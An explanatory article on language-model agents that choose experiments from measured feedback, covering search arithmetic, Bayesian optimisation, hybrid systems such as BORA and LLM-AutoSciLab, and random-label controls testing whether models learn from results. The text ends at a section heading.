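# AI agents that plan research by repeatedly checking experimental results

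## How does working from experimental feedback differ from asking a model once?

A language model is a computer program, trained on a very large body of text, that produces new text in reply to the text it receives. Most people use one by typing a question and reading the reply. Researchers have also connected language models to databases, simulation software and laboratory robots, so that a model can propose an experiment, receive the measurement and use it to propose another. Chemists, biologists, materials scientists and programmers now work with these systems, mostly on narrow problems and with people setting the goal.

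To illustrate the difference, suppose biologists want to find the threshold dose of a new antifungal compound, the lowest dose that stops a strain of yeast from growing. They can prepare 1,024 doses, numbered from weakest to strongest, and are sure that the threshold is one of them. Every dose above the threshold also stops growth, so a single test shows only whether the threshold is above the tested dose.

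### One task, three workflows

In a one-shot query, the researcher sends a single request and the model answers from what it learned in training, without new experimental data. If the researcher asks for a compound's threshold dose and someone has published it, or published the threshold for a close chemical relative, the answer may be about right. If chemists made the compound last week, the answer is an extrapolation, even if it is worded confidently. It is often better to ask for a list of doses to test, but the model would have to draw up the whole list before any results existed.

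Suppose instead that she keeps the conversation open. The model suggests dose 512, she runs the test and types in "no growth", and the model suggests 256. The model is now getting feedback, which is the measured result of an experiment, returned to whoever chooses the next one. Each cycle of proposing, testing and reading the result is a round, and a round can include one test or a batch of tests run in parallel. This set-up is called human-in-the-loop because a person approves, corrects or carries out some of the steps. The model has only the results she types in, so it may miss a plate she left out because it looked odd, or have to wait because she has gone home.

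People can take part in other ways too. *AIMBio-Mat* (2026) proposes a materials-research platform in which software suggests a short list of experiments and experts approve, revise or reject them. *Towards Agentic Intelligence for Materials Science* (2026) describes BOARS, a system in which an operator changes the search's target by voting measurements up or down while the experiment runs.

An agent is a language model that acts through tools, receives the results and uses them to choose its next action. A tool is any program or instrument the model can operate by writing a command, such as a literature search, a pipetting robot or a plate reader that measures how cloudy a yeast culture has become. In the yeast task, the agent would send a dose to the robot, get the growth curve from the reader and pick the next dose. The set-up is a closed loop if the results of each round determine the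 next without a person choosing the experiments. People still pick the compound, set the limits and refill the robot.

In *Closing the Analyze-to-Design Gap*, Liu, Isbrandt and Katzenburg (2026) built an agent of this kind. It submitted measurement jobs, interpreted mass spectra and light-absorption data, flagged failed experiments and ranked a set of oxidants. It needed authorisation for any operation that would change the state of the equipment. Its ranking matched but did not improve on the one a conventional script produced, and organic chemists confirmed its reading of the spectra. These results are decent evidence that an agent can handle its own instrument data on a well-defined problem.

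An agent with direct access to data is limited by its model's context window, the amount of text the model can take into account at once. Ten results of the form "dose 512, no growth" fill a few lines, but the raw growth curves of several thousand cultures may not fit. If they don't, the agent has to work from summaries or from files that it saves and reopens.

### What feedback saves and what it costs

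If the laboratory must choose all its tests in advance, it has to test 1,023 doses to be certain of the answer. The strongest dose needs no test because growth is sure to stop there. Skipping any other dose could leave the answer uncertain. Without a test at dose 700, for example, thresholds of 700 and 701 would produce the same results at every other dose.

Choosing each test after seeing the last result requires far fewer tests than choosing them all in advance. With 1,024 candidates, a test at dose 512 rules out half of them whatever the result. Each later test halves the remainder, so ten tests leave one candidate, because 2¹⁰ = 1,024.

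Testing doses in batches falls between testing them one at a time and testing them all at once. A batch of p evenly spread doses divides the remaining candidates into p + 1 groups, and the results show which group contains the threshold, so r rounds can distinguish (p + 1)ʳ candidates. With 31 tests per round, the laboratory needs two rounds for 1,024 candidates: the first divides them into 32 groups of 32, and the second finds the dose within the right group. With three tests per round, it keeps a quarter of the candidates each time and needs five rounds, since 4⁵ = 1,024. No scheme with the same batch size can guarantee finding the dose in fewer rounds. Snir proved in 1985 that searching n ordered entries with p comparisons per step takes log(n + 1)/log(p + 1) steps, rounded up, and n is 1,023 in this example. Huseynzade (2025) restates the result in *An Exact Rounds-versus-Queries Trade-off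 for Pointer Chasing, Machine-Checked in Lean 4*.

The table adds the waiting time, assumed to be four days a round because yeast growth experiments typically take that long on the robot that Sparkes, Aubrey and colleagues (2010) describe in *Towards Robot Scientists for autonomous scientific discovery*.

| Rounds | Tests per round | Tests in all | Waiting time |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 1,023 | 1,023 | 4 days |
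| 2 | 31 | 62 | 8 days |
| 5 | 3 | 15 | 20 days |
| 10 | 1 | 10 | 40 days |

Feedback reduces the number of experiments but adds waiting time, and most of the reduction comes in the early rounds. Going from one round to two removes 961 tests and adds four days, while going from five to ten removes five tests and adds twenty days. A laboratory whose robot fills 96 wells at a time has little reason to go past two rounds here. If each test used up a scarce sample and took an hour, ten rounds would be the obvious choice.

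### When feedback saves little

The yeast task suits feedback unusually well because the doses have an order, so one result determines the outcome for hundreds of untested doses. Without that order, most of the advantage disappears. Suppose the laboratory has 1,024 unrelated compounds, exactly one of which kills the yeast, and a failed test on one gives no hint about the others. In *Searching, Sorting, and Cake Cutting in Rounds*, Brânzei, Paparas and Recker (2020) showed that finding one item among n in k rounds then takes about n(k + 1)/(2k) tests on average, or 1,024 tests in one round, 768 in two and roughly 512 with no limit on rounds. Feedback halves the work at best, and only because the laboratory can stop once it has found the compound. Most real chemistry lies somewhere between the two tasks, since similar compounds often behave alike.

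Noise reduces the saving. If each reading has a one-in-ten chance of being wrong, the ten-test search finds the right dose only about 35% of the time (0.9¹⁰), because one early error sends every later test into the wrong half. Running each test three times and taking the majority result raises the figure to about 75%, but requires 30 tests. Five repeats raise it to about 92% with 50 tests, still far fewer than 1,023. *Interactive Machine Learning* (2025) uses the noiseless threshold as its standard example of an exponential saving and warns that such savings typically need simple problems and favourable noise.

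Sometimes a laboratory can plan a good batch of experiments without waiting for any results. *TALK* (Huang, Shen and colleagues, 2026) selects one batch of protein variants to measure so that a statistical model, a Gaussian process, can predict the rest. As long as the model's settings stay fixed, how much the measurements reduce its uncertainty depends on which variants the laboratory measures, not on the results, so waiting for results would not improve the choice. If the batch is large enough, further rounds add only delay, expense and differences between batches. The method generally improved predictions in tests on existing data sets, and Huang and colleagues allow for more rounds if the first batch falls short. The argument for a single batch is strongest when the goal is to predict all the variants. A laboratory that wants only the best variant has more to gain from early results,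 because it can use them to avoid testing unpromising groups of variants.

There are also problems where using fewer rounds requires many more look-ups, because each result reveals where to look next. Huseynzade analyses a trail of k steps with m possible places at every step, and finds that each round removed adds exactly m − 1 look-ups. With ten steps and 100 places per step, the search takes 10 look-ups in ten rounds or 901 in one. *Efficient nonmyopic active search with applications in drug and materials discovery* (2018) contains a related proof that, in some searches for rare targets, the advantage of choosing experiments one at a time over choosing them in batches grows at least in proportion to the batch size. The proof uses specially constructed cases, so it gives a reason for caution about large batches but doesn't predict their effect in any particular laboratory.

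### Automation and iteration

An automated robot that repeats a fixed protocol can run thousands of tests without any result affecting what it does next. The work becomes iterative when a measured result changes the next experiment. *Molecular LLM Agents* (Li, Zhang and colleagues, 2026), a survey of agents that work on molecules, builds this distinction into a four-level scale. The scale applies to the yeast laboratory as follows:

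| Level | What the system does | In the yeast laboratory |
|---|---|---|
| L1 | Gives advice or runs a fixed workflow | A robot tests the same 1,023 doses on every new strain |
| L2 | Changes a scientific decision because of computed evidence | An agent simulates several compounds and drops the weak ones |
| L3 | Designs and runs a physical experiment and uses what comes back | An agent sees that the control culture died and rejects the plate |
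| Iterative L3 | Lets a measured result pick the next physical experiment | Growth at dose 512 leads the agent to test 768 |
| L4 | Chooses new scientific questions from accumulated evidence | An agent drops the dose work to study why one strain resists |

Levels L2 to L4 also require that the loop contain no mandatory human gate, which Li and colleagues define as an intervention the ordinary workflow cannot continue without. A person who must check each protocol before the robot starts is a gate, but someone who only watches or can press an emergency stop is not. The survey therefore places AutoLabs, which requires such a check, at L2, even though it writes hardware-ready protocols. LLM-RDF, which used measured reaction yields to select the next reaction conditions, reaches iterative L3, and no system in the survey reaches L4.

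The scale ranks systems by autonomy, which is separate from iteration, so a system at a low level may still use its data. The researcher who types her results into a chat window iterates in every round, but her set-up stays at L1 because nothing happens until she acts.

Surveys also disagree about how many systems have closed the loop. *Autonomous Research Agents* (2026) counts only nine in its collection. In seven of them a program does the checking, and in another the only evidence is its authors' claim. The ninth, a 2020 materials system called CAMEO, is the only one whose loop was externally validated by physical experiment. Li and colleagues credit several more laboratories with choosing experiments based on measurements, but their criterion is whether a result changed the next step, which is easier to show than outside validation.

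### Code, the wet laboratory and the clinic

The time and money each round takes depend on where the result comes from. A short program returns its result in seconds for almost nothing, and running it again usually gives the same answer. *Closing the Loop in AI-Driven Biomedical Discovery* (2026) notes that in mathematics and program search, methods that generate and score huge numbers of candidates have improved bounds on problems that had been open for decades. *Beyond Fixed Representations* (2026) finds that AI discovery has moved fastest where checking is cheap and automatic. An agent that works on code can therefore run thousands of rounds. But a computed score is often a proxy for what researchers want to measure. Software can estimate in moments how tightly a drug molecule binds to a protein, but Li and colleagues caution against treating such scores as ground truth.

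A wet laboratory, where people or robots handle real chemicals and cells, gives results about the thing itself, at a higher price. Every test uses up material and instrument time. Chen, Wang and colleagues (2026), in *Agentic AI for Self-Driving Laboratories in Soft Matter*, describe the setting as one of expensive actions, noisy and delayed feedback, and conditions that drift over time. More robots raise the number of tests without shortening the wait for any one of them. Sparkes and colleagues' robot could start up to 1,000 experiments a day, and each still took about four days. Machines also break. At the A-Lab in Berkeley, where robots make and test new materials overnight, a jammed rack halts the work and sends an alert to a sleeping graduate student, according to Scientific American's *The lab never sleeps. Can the science keep up?*

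Clinical outcomes can take months to appear. Patients also differ far more than yeast cultures do, and a patient who recovers might have recovered anyway, so doctors need groups of patients to learn what researchers can learn from a single well in the laboratory. The halving search also fails because it saves tests by starting in the middle of the range, and no ethics committee would let a trial of a new drug start at dose 512 of 1,024. For safety, trials start at a low dose and increase it, which gives up much of the saving. An agent that performs well on code has therefore practiced with a kind of feedback that a clinic can't provide.

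### From Adam to language-model agents

Closed loops are older than language models. *Embodied Science Agents* (2026) traces them to the 1970s and 1980s, when chemists used a simple step-by-step search to tune reaction conditions. The landmark is Adam, a "Robot Scientist" that Ross King and his colleagues built to study yeast genes. The team's first paper on the approach, *Functional genomic hypothesis generation and experimentation by a robot scientist* (2004), reported that choosing experiments intelligently cost a third as much as always taking the cheapest one and a hundredth as much as choosing at random. Adam, commissioned at the end of 2005, looked for the genes behind "orphan" enzymes, which biologists know exist in yeast but have not matched to a gene. It proposed a candidate gene based on similar genes in other organisms, worked out which nutrients should alter the growth of yeast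 lacking that gene, grew the cultures, analysed the growth curves and updated its model of yeast metabolism. Sparkes and colleagues report that Adam tested 20 hypotheses about 13 enzymes and confirmed 12. People checked three of those by hand and found support for six more in the literature. Its builders judge that Adam was wrong to credit one gene with making a particular enzyme, because the gene's role in regulating metabolism could explain the same growth curves. Adam's model could not represent that kind of regulation, so more rounds of the same experiments would not have exposed the mistake.

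King's group followed Adam with Eve, a robot for early drug discovery, which *The Past and Future of AI Scientists* (King, 2026) regards as the ancestor of today's self-driving laboratories. These laboratories use optimisation, in which a statistical model predicts the outcome of each possible experiment and a formula called an acquisition rule picks the next one. CAMEO searched for new inorganic materials this way. Language-model agents arrived in 2023 with Coscientist, which searched documentation, wrote code and ran chemistry experiments on automated equipment. ChemCrow connected a language model to 18 chemistry tools, and by 2026 an OpenAI agent was directing protein-production experiments in a robotic laboratory at Ginkgo Bioworks. A language model has broader knowledge than an optimiser and can take instructions in plain English, but it still depends on the same robots, instruments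 and measurements. *From Language Models to World-Acting Systems* (2026) concludes that these agents inherit the engineering demands of the older laboratories and do not replace them.

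## How does an agent choose the next experiment?

The yeast laboratory could find its threshold dose by repeatedly halving the range because the doses had an order. Most experiments can't be chosen this way, so an agent needs to score the experiments it could run, based on what it believes so far and what each result would teach it. Statisticians have worked out exact rules for this scoring. A language-model agent can run a program that applies those rules, or it can choose an experiment using its general knowledge of the subject.

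### Updating a belief

Suppose a yeast strain survives an antifungal compound, and biologists have traced its resistance to one of four genes, W, X, Y or Z. They have no reason to favour any of them, so each starts with a 25% probability of being responsible. The biologists can delete one gene, or two at once, and check whether the strain still resists the compound. It loses its resistance if the responsible gene is deleted.

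An agent can use Bayes' rule to update the probability of each hypothesis after a result. It multiplies each hypothesis's old probability by the chance of seeing that result if the hypothesis were true, then divides each product by the sum of the products so that the new probabilities add up to 1. In the table below, the biologists delete W and X together, one reading in ten is wrong, and the strain appears to lose its resistance.

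| Responsible gene | Probability before | Chance of this result | Product | Probability after |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| W | 0.25 | 0.9 | 0.225 | 0.45 |
| X | 0.25 | 0.9 | 0.225 | 0.45 |
| Y | 0.25 | 0.1 | 0.025 | 0.05 |
| Z | 0.25 | 0.1 | 0.025 | 0.05 |

Y and Z stay at 5% each because the reading may be wrong. If the biologists had treated the test as error-free, both would have dropped to zero, and no later result could have raised them again.

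### Expected information gain

The biologists have to choose an experiment before they know its result, so they need a score that averages over the possible results. Expected information gain is the current uncertainty minus the average uncertainty after the result. The usual measure of uncertainty is entropy, which is the sum of p × log₂(1/p) over all the possibilities, where p is the probability of each one. Four equally likely genes give 4 × 0.25 × 2 = 2 bits of entropy, which two yes-or-no questions can resolve.

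This calculation assumes for now that readings contain no errors. Deleting W alone removes the resistance with probability 1/4, which identifies the gene and leaves 0 bits of uncertainty. With probability 3/4 the strain stays resistant, which leaves three equally likely genes, or log₂3 = 1.58 bits. The average remaining uncertainty is 1.19 bits, so the single deletion gains 0.81 bits. Deleting W and X together leaves two equally likely genes after either result, or 1 bit, so the double deletion gains 1 bit. That is the most any test with two possible results can gain, and each halving of the dose range gained the same amount.

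Errors reduce the information gain. If one reading in ten is wrong, the double deletion leaves the probabilities in the table (or their mirror image), with 1.47 bits of uncertainty remaining, and its gain falls to 0.53 bits. The single deletion's gain falls to 0.41 bits, so the double deletion is still the better test.

An agent can use the same calculation to decide whether to repeat a test. After the result in the table, deleting W and X again would yield only 0.21 bits, while deleting W and Y would yield 0.53. The second test would yield more because it distinguishes between the two leading genes, whereas repeating the first would only check the earlier reading.

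The score also equals the uncertainty about the result minus the uncertainty that would remain if the biologists knew the responsible gene. For the noisy double deletion, that is 1 bit minus 0.47 bits of reading error. A good experiment is therefore one for which the hypotheses make firm, conflicting predictions. A test whose result is hard to predict only because the instrument is unreliable scores close to zero.

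The score depends on the list of hypotheses. If a fifth gene causes the resistance, the calculation will still split all the probability among W, X, Y and Z. Adam, the robot scientist, had this problem when its model could not represent the way one gene regulated metabolism. The basic score also leaves out the price of the test, so a laboratory may prefer to divide the gain by that price.

### Bayesian optimisation

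A laboratory often wants the best result more than the right explanation. For example, a chemist may want the conditions that give the highest yield and care little about why they work. Bayesian optimisation is the standard method for this, and many self-driving laboratories use it. In each round, the program refits its statistical model to all the results so far, then picks the untested experiments that the acquisition rule scores highest (MacKnight, Regio and colleagues, 2025, *Pre-trained knowledge elevates large language models beyond traditional chemical reaction optimizers*).

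The statistical model is usually a Gaussian process, which gives a predicted result (the mean) and a standard deviation for every possible experiment. The standard deviation measures how far off the prediction might be. The model assumes similar experiments give similar results. Suppose a chemist expects a yield of about 50% at any temperature, with a standard deviation of 10 points, and then measures exactly 60% at 60 °C. If the model assumes a correlation of 0.8 between yields at 60 °C and 65 °C, its prediction for 65 °C rises to 50 + 0.8 × 10 = 58%, and the standard deviation shrinks to 10 × √(1 − 0.8²) = 6 points. At 100 °C, where the assumed correlation is only 0.1, the prediction rises to 51% and the standard deviation stays near 10.

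The upper-confidence-bound rule scores each candidate as its mean plus a weight times its standard deviation. Take two candidates, on any scale where higher is better:

| Candidate | Mean | Standard deviation | Score at weight 1 | Score at weight 0.5 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| A | 5 | 0.5 | 5.5 | 5.25 |
| B | 4 | 2 | 6 | 5 |

With a weight of 1 the laboratory tests B, with a weight of 0.5 it tests A, and the choice changes at 2/3. Testing B is exploration, because B is uncertain and might turn out much better than expected, while testing A is exploitation, because A already looks good. Too much exploitation can leave the search stuck on a mediocre option, and too much exploration spends the budget on poor ones. B's score of 6 is not its expected result. If the laboratory tests B and reliably measures 3, B's standard deviation falls almost to zero and A then has the higher score.

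Other acquisition rules can rank the same two candidates differently. Suppose the best result so far is 5. A has a 50% chance of beating it and B has a 31% chance, so a rule based on the probability of improvement selects A. Expected improvement also counts the size of the possible gain. It is about 0.2 for A and about 0.4 for B, so a rule based on it selects B.

These rules are designed to find high values, so they may avoid an experiment that would settle a scientific question. Suppose one of a chemist's two theories predicts a 2% yield for a reaction and the other predicts 15%. The reaction is a poor choice for the optimiser because both yields are low, but it could be the best test of the theories.

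### What a language model adds, and what it lacks

A Gaussian process usually starts with no knowledge of chemistry. In *Language-Based Bayesian Optimization Research Assistant (BORA)*, Cissé, Evangelopoulos and colleagues note that Bayesian optimisation often begins with random or evenly spread samples, which makes the early rounds slow. A language model has knowledge from its training, so it can suggest sensible conditions in the first round. It can also propose a mechanism to explain its choice, for example that a bulky molecule is blocking the catalyst and a smaller one should work better. A chemist can check that explanation against what is known or test it separately.

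A language model can also widen the search by proposing a solvent that nobody listed, or an equation of a different form from the ones under consideration. An optimiser scores only the candidates that someone has described to it in advance.

Compared with a Gaussian process, a language model mainly lacks a dependable estimate of its own uncertainty. A Gaussian process calculates its standard deviation from stated assumptions and the data. The assumptions can be wrong, but a researcher can check how often real results fall within the predicted range. A language model can write that it is 90% sure even when nothing ties that figure to how often it is right. EPFL's *An AI capable of doubt can optimize scientific discovery* warns that a model's apparent confidence does not reliably show whether its suggestion is correct. Cissé and colleagues add that language models working alone as optimisers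 lack the mathematical guarantees of Bayesian optimisation.

MacKnight and colleagues found two practical weaknesses in the language models. Some models suggested the same experiment more than once despite instructions not to, and those that repeated experiments most tended to settle early on poor conditions. A short program that rejects duplicates would fix this. The second weakness, which is harder to fix, involves conflicting measurements. One data set had about three measurements for each set of conditions, and these sometimes disagreed. The models looked better when the researchers scored each choice by its highest measurement and worse when they used the lowest. They suspect that the models gave too much weight to single good readings. A Gaussian process that allows for measurement error would average the repeated measurements.

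*LLMs for Bayesian Optimization in Scientific Domains* (2025) concludes that language models hold useful prior knowledge but need a separate mechanism for updating beliefs and selecting experiments. Hybrid designs are meant to add this mechanism to a language model.

### Hybrid designs

In one kind of hybrid, a language model turns a written description of each experiment, such as a list of reagents and a temperature, into a row of numbers, and a statistical model uses those numbers to predict the result. Descriptions with similar meanings get similar numbers. Kristiadi, Strieth-Kalthoff and colleagues (2024), in *A Sober Look at LLMs for Material Discovery*, found that this helped the search for molecules only if the language model had been trained on data from the field. *Large language models as uncertainty-calibrated optimizers for experimental discovery* (2025) presents GOLLuM, which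 pairs a language model with a Gaussian process. When the search started from ten failures on a reaction widely used to make drugs, GOLLuM raised the share of high-yield conditions found within 50 experiments from 24% to 43%. It also had the best average rank across 19 problems.

BORA, the system that Cissé and colleagues built, alternates between the two methods. A Gaussian process runs the search until progress stalls, and its average uncertainty then determines how much the language model contributes:

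- Above 50% of the highest uncertainty seen so far, the language model proposes new experiments itself.
- Between 30% and 50%, the acquisition rule supplies five candidates and the language model picks two.
- Below 30%, the Gaussian process carries on alone.

The program waits a certain number of rounds before it declares a stall, starting at six for a problem with nine variables. It shortens the wait when the language model's suggestions turn out well and lengthens it when they turn out badly. Cissé and colleagues set the percentages by trial and error. They report substantial gains on four real-world tasks. The design keeps costs down by calling the language model only occasionally. *Unleashing LLMs in Bayesian Optimization* instead uses the language model's preferences to guide the search in every round.

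A hybrid isn't always the best choice. In *Can We Automate Scientific Reasoning in Closed Loop Experiments*, a 2026 study from the University of Liverpool, where BORA was also developed, a language model alone sometimes beat both Bayesian optimisation and the hybrids.

### LLM-AutoSciLab

The hybrids above look for the best conditions. Kabra, Abhyankar and colleagues (2026), in *LLM-AutoSciLab*, built one that looks for the right explanation, such as the equation behind an enzyme's speed or the network of genes that switch each other on and off. It works as follows:

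1. A small language model proposes explanations in batches of five. A program discards the unusable ones and groups the rest by their form. It stops when a new batch barely changes the mix, or after 20 proposals.
2. A second, main language model receives these groups with the results so far. It names a leading hypothesis and several rivals, and suggests ranges of conditions where tests could tell them apart.
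3. The program calculates what each hypothesis predicts at many points in those ranges. It runs a few of the experiments where the predictions differ most.
4. At intervals, the program refits the hypotheses to all the data and searches for better-fitting versions.
5. The program repeats the fit on random resamples of the data to see whether the predictions hold steady. Once its confidence score passes 0.9, it stops separating rivals and chooses experiments that pin down the details of the leading explanation.

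An enzyme example shows why disagreement between hypotheses is a useful guide to the next experiment. Suppose one hypothesis is that the reaction speeds up with more raw material and then levels off, at a rate of 100S/(1 + S), where S is the concentration. Another is that too much raw material slows the enzyme down, at a rate of 100S/(1 + S + S²/10). At a concentration of 0.1, both predict a rate of about 9.1, so a measurement there can't distinguish them. At 100, they predict 99 and 9.1, so even a rough measurement could.

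For equations, the disagreement score is the standard deviation of the logarithms of the predictions. It is simpler than expected information gain because it ignores how probable each hypothesis is and how noisy the reading will be. One implausible hypothesis with extreme predictions could therefore lead the agent to run tests that teach it little. The general idea is old. Kabra and colleagues cite a 1967 paper by George Box and William Hill on telling mechanistic models apart.

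Kabra and colleagues tested the system on three sets of simulated problems, with GPT-4o-mini, a small and by now dated OpenAI model, as the main language model:

| Problems | Measure | LLM-AutoSciLab | Best competing method |
|---|---|---|---|
| Altered laws of physics | Right form of equation | 67.6% | 24.5% |
| Enzyme reactions | Right form of equation | 35.1% | 31.6% |
| Gene networks | Whole network correct | 31.1% | 6.7% |

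An equation can fit the data well and still be the wrong law. On the physics problems, PySR, a program that searches for equations to fit a fixed set of data, matched the numbers almost exactly in 74.5% of the tasks but found the right form of equation in only 24.1%. When Kabra and colleagues removed the disagreement-based choice of experiments, their own system performed substantially worse on all three sets.

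On the enzyme tasks, LLM-AutoSciLab's strongest competitor was a Bayesian design program with a fixed library of textbook mechanisms, which also picked experiments where its hypotheses disagreed. The program scored 77.8% on the easy tasks, against 55.6% for LLM-AutoSciLab, and the two were nearly level on the medium ones. On the hard tasks, many of which use mechanisms outside the textbook set, the program scored 0% and LLM-AutoSciLab 42.9%. This suggests that the language model contributed mainly by supplying hypotheses that the library lacked. However, the gap on the hard tasks is weak evidence, because the published percentages are consistent only if the program ran on 38 tasks, three of them hard, and LLM-AutoSciLab ran on 57, 21 of them hard.

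Other details also call for caution. The simulators returned readings without noise by default. When Kabra and colleagues added moderate noise, the system recovered far fewer complete gene networks but still found many individual links. The program could also keep an equation from partway through a run because it scored better against the true answer, which a real laboratory would not have. Kabra and colleagues claim that the system needs two to five times fewer experiments than the strongest competing method, but their figures are inconsistent. Language models without the loop needed at least 5.2 times as many experiments according to the main text, but less than three times as many on the physics problems according to the appendix. The system has not yet been shown to work with real instruments.

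### Which method suits which problem

MacKnight and colleagues ran the largest direct comparison of language models and Bayesian optimisation on chemical reactions. They used six published data sets in which chemists had measured every combination of the listed ingredients and conditions, so a program could look up the result of any choice. Eighteen language models and six versions of Bayesian optimisation each made 20 attempts per data set, with 20 rounds in each attempt. On one data set, even random choices usually reached nearly 100%, so it was of little use for comparing the methods.

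*When Do LLMs Improve Bayesian Optimization?*, a comparison from a NeurIPS 2025 workshop, covers molecules and proteins. The table combines the two comparisons with the enzyme results.

| Problem | What did better | Source |
|---|---|---|
| Well-studied reactions with many listed options and few good ones | Language model alone | MacKnight and colleagues |
| A less-studied reaction with two goals and conflicting repeat measurements | Bayesian optimisation | MacKnight and colleagues |
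| Molecules written as strings of text | Language-model agent with chemistry and statistics tools | *When Do LLMs Improve Bayesian Optimization?* |
| Short protein segments of four amino acids | Reasoning model without tools | *When Do LLMs Improve Bayesian Optimization?* |
| Enzyme mechanisms from a standard library | Bayesian design with that library | Kabra and colleagues |

The molecule and protein results differ because the models have more trouble reading molecules than short protein segments. Chemists often write a molecule as a SMILES string, which encodes its atoms and bonds in letters and symbols. Reasoning models read these strings poorly and struggled with long lists of them, so software that could analyse the structures and filter the candidates helped a great deal. A protein segment of four amino acids can be written as four letters, and the model could apply its knowledge of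 biochemistry directly. The agents did worse on the protein task because they relied too heavily on their tools.

Giving a language model more information can also hurt its performance. *Bayesian Optimization for Biochemical Discovery with LLMs*, which covers the same two kinds of problem, found that models fixated on irrelevant details and sometimes did better when the researchers withheld information.

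MacKnight and colleagues recommend Bayesian optimisation for continuous settings such as temperature, for problems with several goals and for unfamiliar chemistry. However, they tested no continuous settings, and their advice on problems with several goals rests on one data set. On that data set, some language models improved substantially once the researchers gave them the paper describing the reaction, so part of the difficulty was a lack of background knowledge.

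The language models may have done well because they had seen the published results in training. MacKnight and colleagues argue against this because the models also did well on a recent data set that was unlikely to be in their training data. This is fair evidence that the models had not just memorised the results. But the reaction in that data set, amide coupling, is among the most familiar in medicinal chemistry, so the result doesn't show much about how the models would do on new chemistry.

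The strength of the classical method also matters. MacKnight and colleagues used standard Gaussian processes, and their results depended on how they described the chemicals to the model. In *Practical Bayesian Optimization for Scientific Discovery*, Chaudhry, Murphy and colleagues (2026) replaced the Gaussian process with a neural network that used descriptions from models trained on large collections of scientific data. They chose experiments by Thompson sampling, which draws one plausible set of predictions at random and tests the candidate with the best predicted result. Across 61 benchmarks on proteins, DNA, RNA and small molecules, their method beat both Gaussian processes and language models given results in the prompt. A laboratory whose language model beats an off-the-shelf optimiser may therefore gain more from a better optimiser than from a better language model.

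## Do language models learn from the results they are shown?

A Gaussian process updates its predictions by formula after every measurement, but no such rule makes a language model use a new result. The model's weights, the numbers that store what it learned in training, stay fixed while the agent runs, so it can only learn from a result by reading it in the prompt. Researchers call this in-context learning, and since 2025 they have disagreed about whether it happens in experimental work.

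The disagreement is hard to settle because an agent can do well without learning from the results. Suppose biologists ask an agent which yeast genes protect against an antifungal compound. It suggests 100 genes, reads the results and suggests 100 more. Both batches include several genes that turn out to have the effect. The agent may have learned from the first batch, or it may have already known the 200 most likely genes from the literature and worked down the list.

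### The random-label control

A random-label control can help tell whether an agent learns from the results or relies on prior knowledge. Researchers run the agent again but shuffle the results among the genes before it sees them, so a gene that did nothing may be labeled a "hit". The prompt keeps the same length, genes and number of hits. The agent should now find fewer hits if it relies on the results, but do as well as before if it works from prior knowledge.

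Rushil Gupta, Jason Hartford and Bang Liu ran this control in *LLMs for Bayesian Optimization in Scientific Domains*, using BioDiscoveryAgent, a 2024 system that gives a language model the results so far and asks which genes to switch off next in human cells. The results came from five published data sets, each covering more than 18,000 genes. The agent chose 128 genes in each of five rounds. The table shows the average number of hits across the data sets.

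| Model | Real results | Shuffled results |
|---|---|---|
| Llama 3.1 8B | 36.5 | 39.1 |
| Qwen2 7B | 27.8 | 30.0 |
| Claude 3.5 Sonnet | 53.1 | 54.1 |

None of the models did worse with false results. This means little for the two small models, because they had almost no advantage over choosing genes at random, which found 30.3 hits. Claude 3.5 Sonnet, a 2024 model from Anthropic, found far more hits than random choice and just as many when the results were false, so its advantage seems to have come from prior knowledge. But with only five runs per data set, the experiment could have missed a modest effect of feedback.

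Gupta and colleagues also compared the two small models with classical methods that used the models' own numerical descriptions of the genes. Linear UCB, which fits a simple linear model and applies the upper-confidence-bound rule, found more hits than the language-model agent in eight of ten comparisons. The Gaussian process found 147.8 hits on one data set but fewer than random choice on the other four. Its published scores are identical for both language models, although the two should have supplied different descriptions, so one set may be a copying error.

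### A nearest-neighbour hybrid

Gupta and colleagues proposed a hybrid, LLMNN, that gives the language model a smaller role. The model names five promising genes per round, and a program fills the batch with the untested genes most similar to each, about 25 per named gene. The similarity scores come from earlier experiments on how cells depend on each gene. If one gene in a group is a hit, the others have a good chance of being hits too.

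With Claude 4 Sonnet, the best version of the hybrid averaged 90.7 hits, while BioDiscoveryAgent averaged 58.6 with the same model and similarity scores. When a program picked the five starting genes at random, the hybrid's average fell to 48.1, so the language model's choices accounted for much of the gain. The comparison did not include a version with shuffled results, so those choices could have come from prior knowledge. Linear UCB averaged 84.2 with the same similarity scores and beat the hybrid on three of the five data sets.

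### The control with newer models

In *Can AI Scientist Agents Learn from Lab-in-the-Loop Feedback?* (March 2026), Wainrib, Bodinier and colleagues at Owkin, a company that develops AI for drug discovery, repeated the control with newer models and many more runs. They used recorded data from Cell Painting, a method that stains cells with fluorescent dyes, photographs them and measures thousands of features, such as the brightness of the nucleus. The data covered about 8,000 genes, each disabled in turn. The agent received one target feature and chose 100 genes in each of ten rounds, trying to find those whose loss changed that feature. They tested eight ways of choosing genes on ten target features and repeated each combination ten times, for 800 runs.

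| What chose the genes | What it had to go on | Mean hits |
|---|---|---|
| Random choice | Nothing | 11.0 |
| Gaussian process | Real results and known protein interactions | 19.5 |
| Claude Sonnet 4.5 | Prior knowledge | 20.1 |
| Claude Sonnet 4.5 | Prior knowledge and real results | 21.8 |
| Claude Sonnet 4.6 | Prior knowledge | 20.4 |
| Claude Sonnet 4.6 | Prior knowledge and shuffled results | 18.4 |
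| Claude Sonnet 4.6 | Prior knowledge and real results | 29.3 |
| Claude Sonnet 4.6 | The same, plus side effects and a list of hypotheses | 31.4 |

Claude Sonnet 4.6 found 10.9 more hits with real results than with shuffled ones, and it did better with real results on all ten features. If feedback made no difference, a gap this consistent would appear about three times in a thousand. The gain over prior knowledge alone averaged 8.9 hits, ranging from 1.5 to 26.1 across features. Without the feature with the largest gain, the average would still be 7.0.

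The 8.9 is the better estimate of how much the results helped, because shuffled results can be worse than none. On two of the hardest features, the agent found 31% and 41% fewer hits with shuffled results than with prior knowledge alone, a larger drop than chance would explain. It had used its budget following false leads. Shuffled results could not have misled an agent that ignored them, so the drop is further evidence that the model was using its results.

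Wainrib and colleagues traced individual runs to see how the agent used its results. One early hit was TAF1, part of the machinery that starts copying genes into RNA. In the next round, the agent tested 14 other TAF genes and found one more hit. In round seven, it tested genes from the system that cells use to dispose of proteins and found six hits. But in its own traced run, the agent without feedback also found six hits in round seven, just by working through its own categories. A run that looks like learning may only be luck, so the averages and the control are stronger evidence than the traces.

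### Why Claude Sonnet 4.5 gained so little

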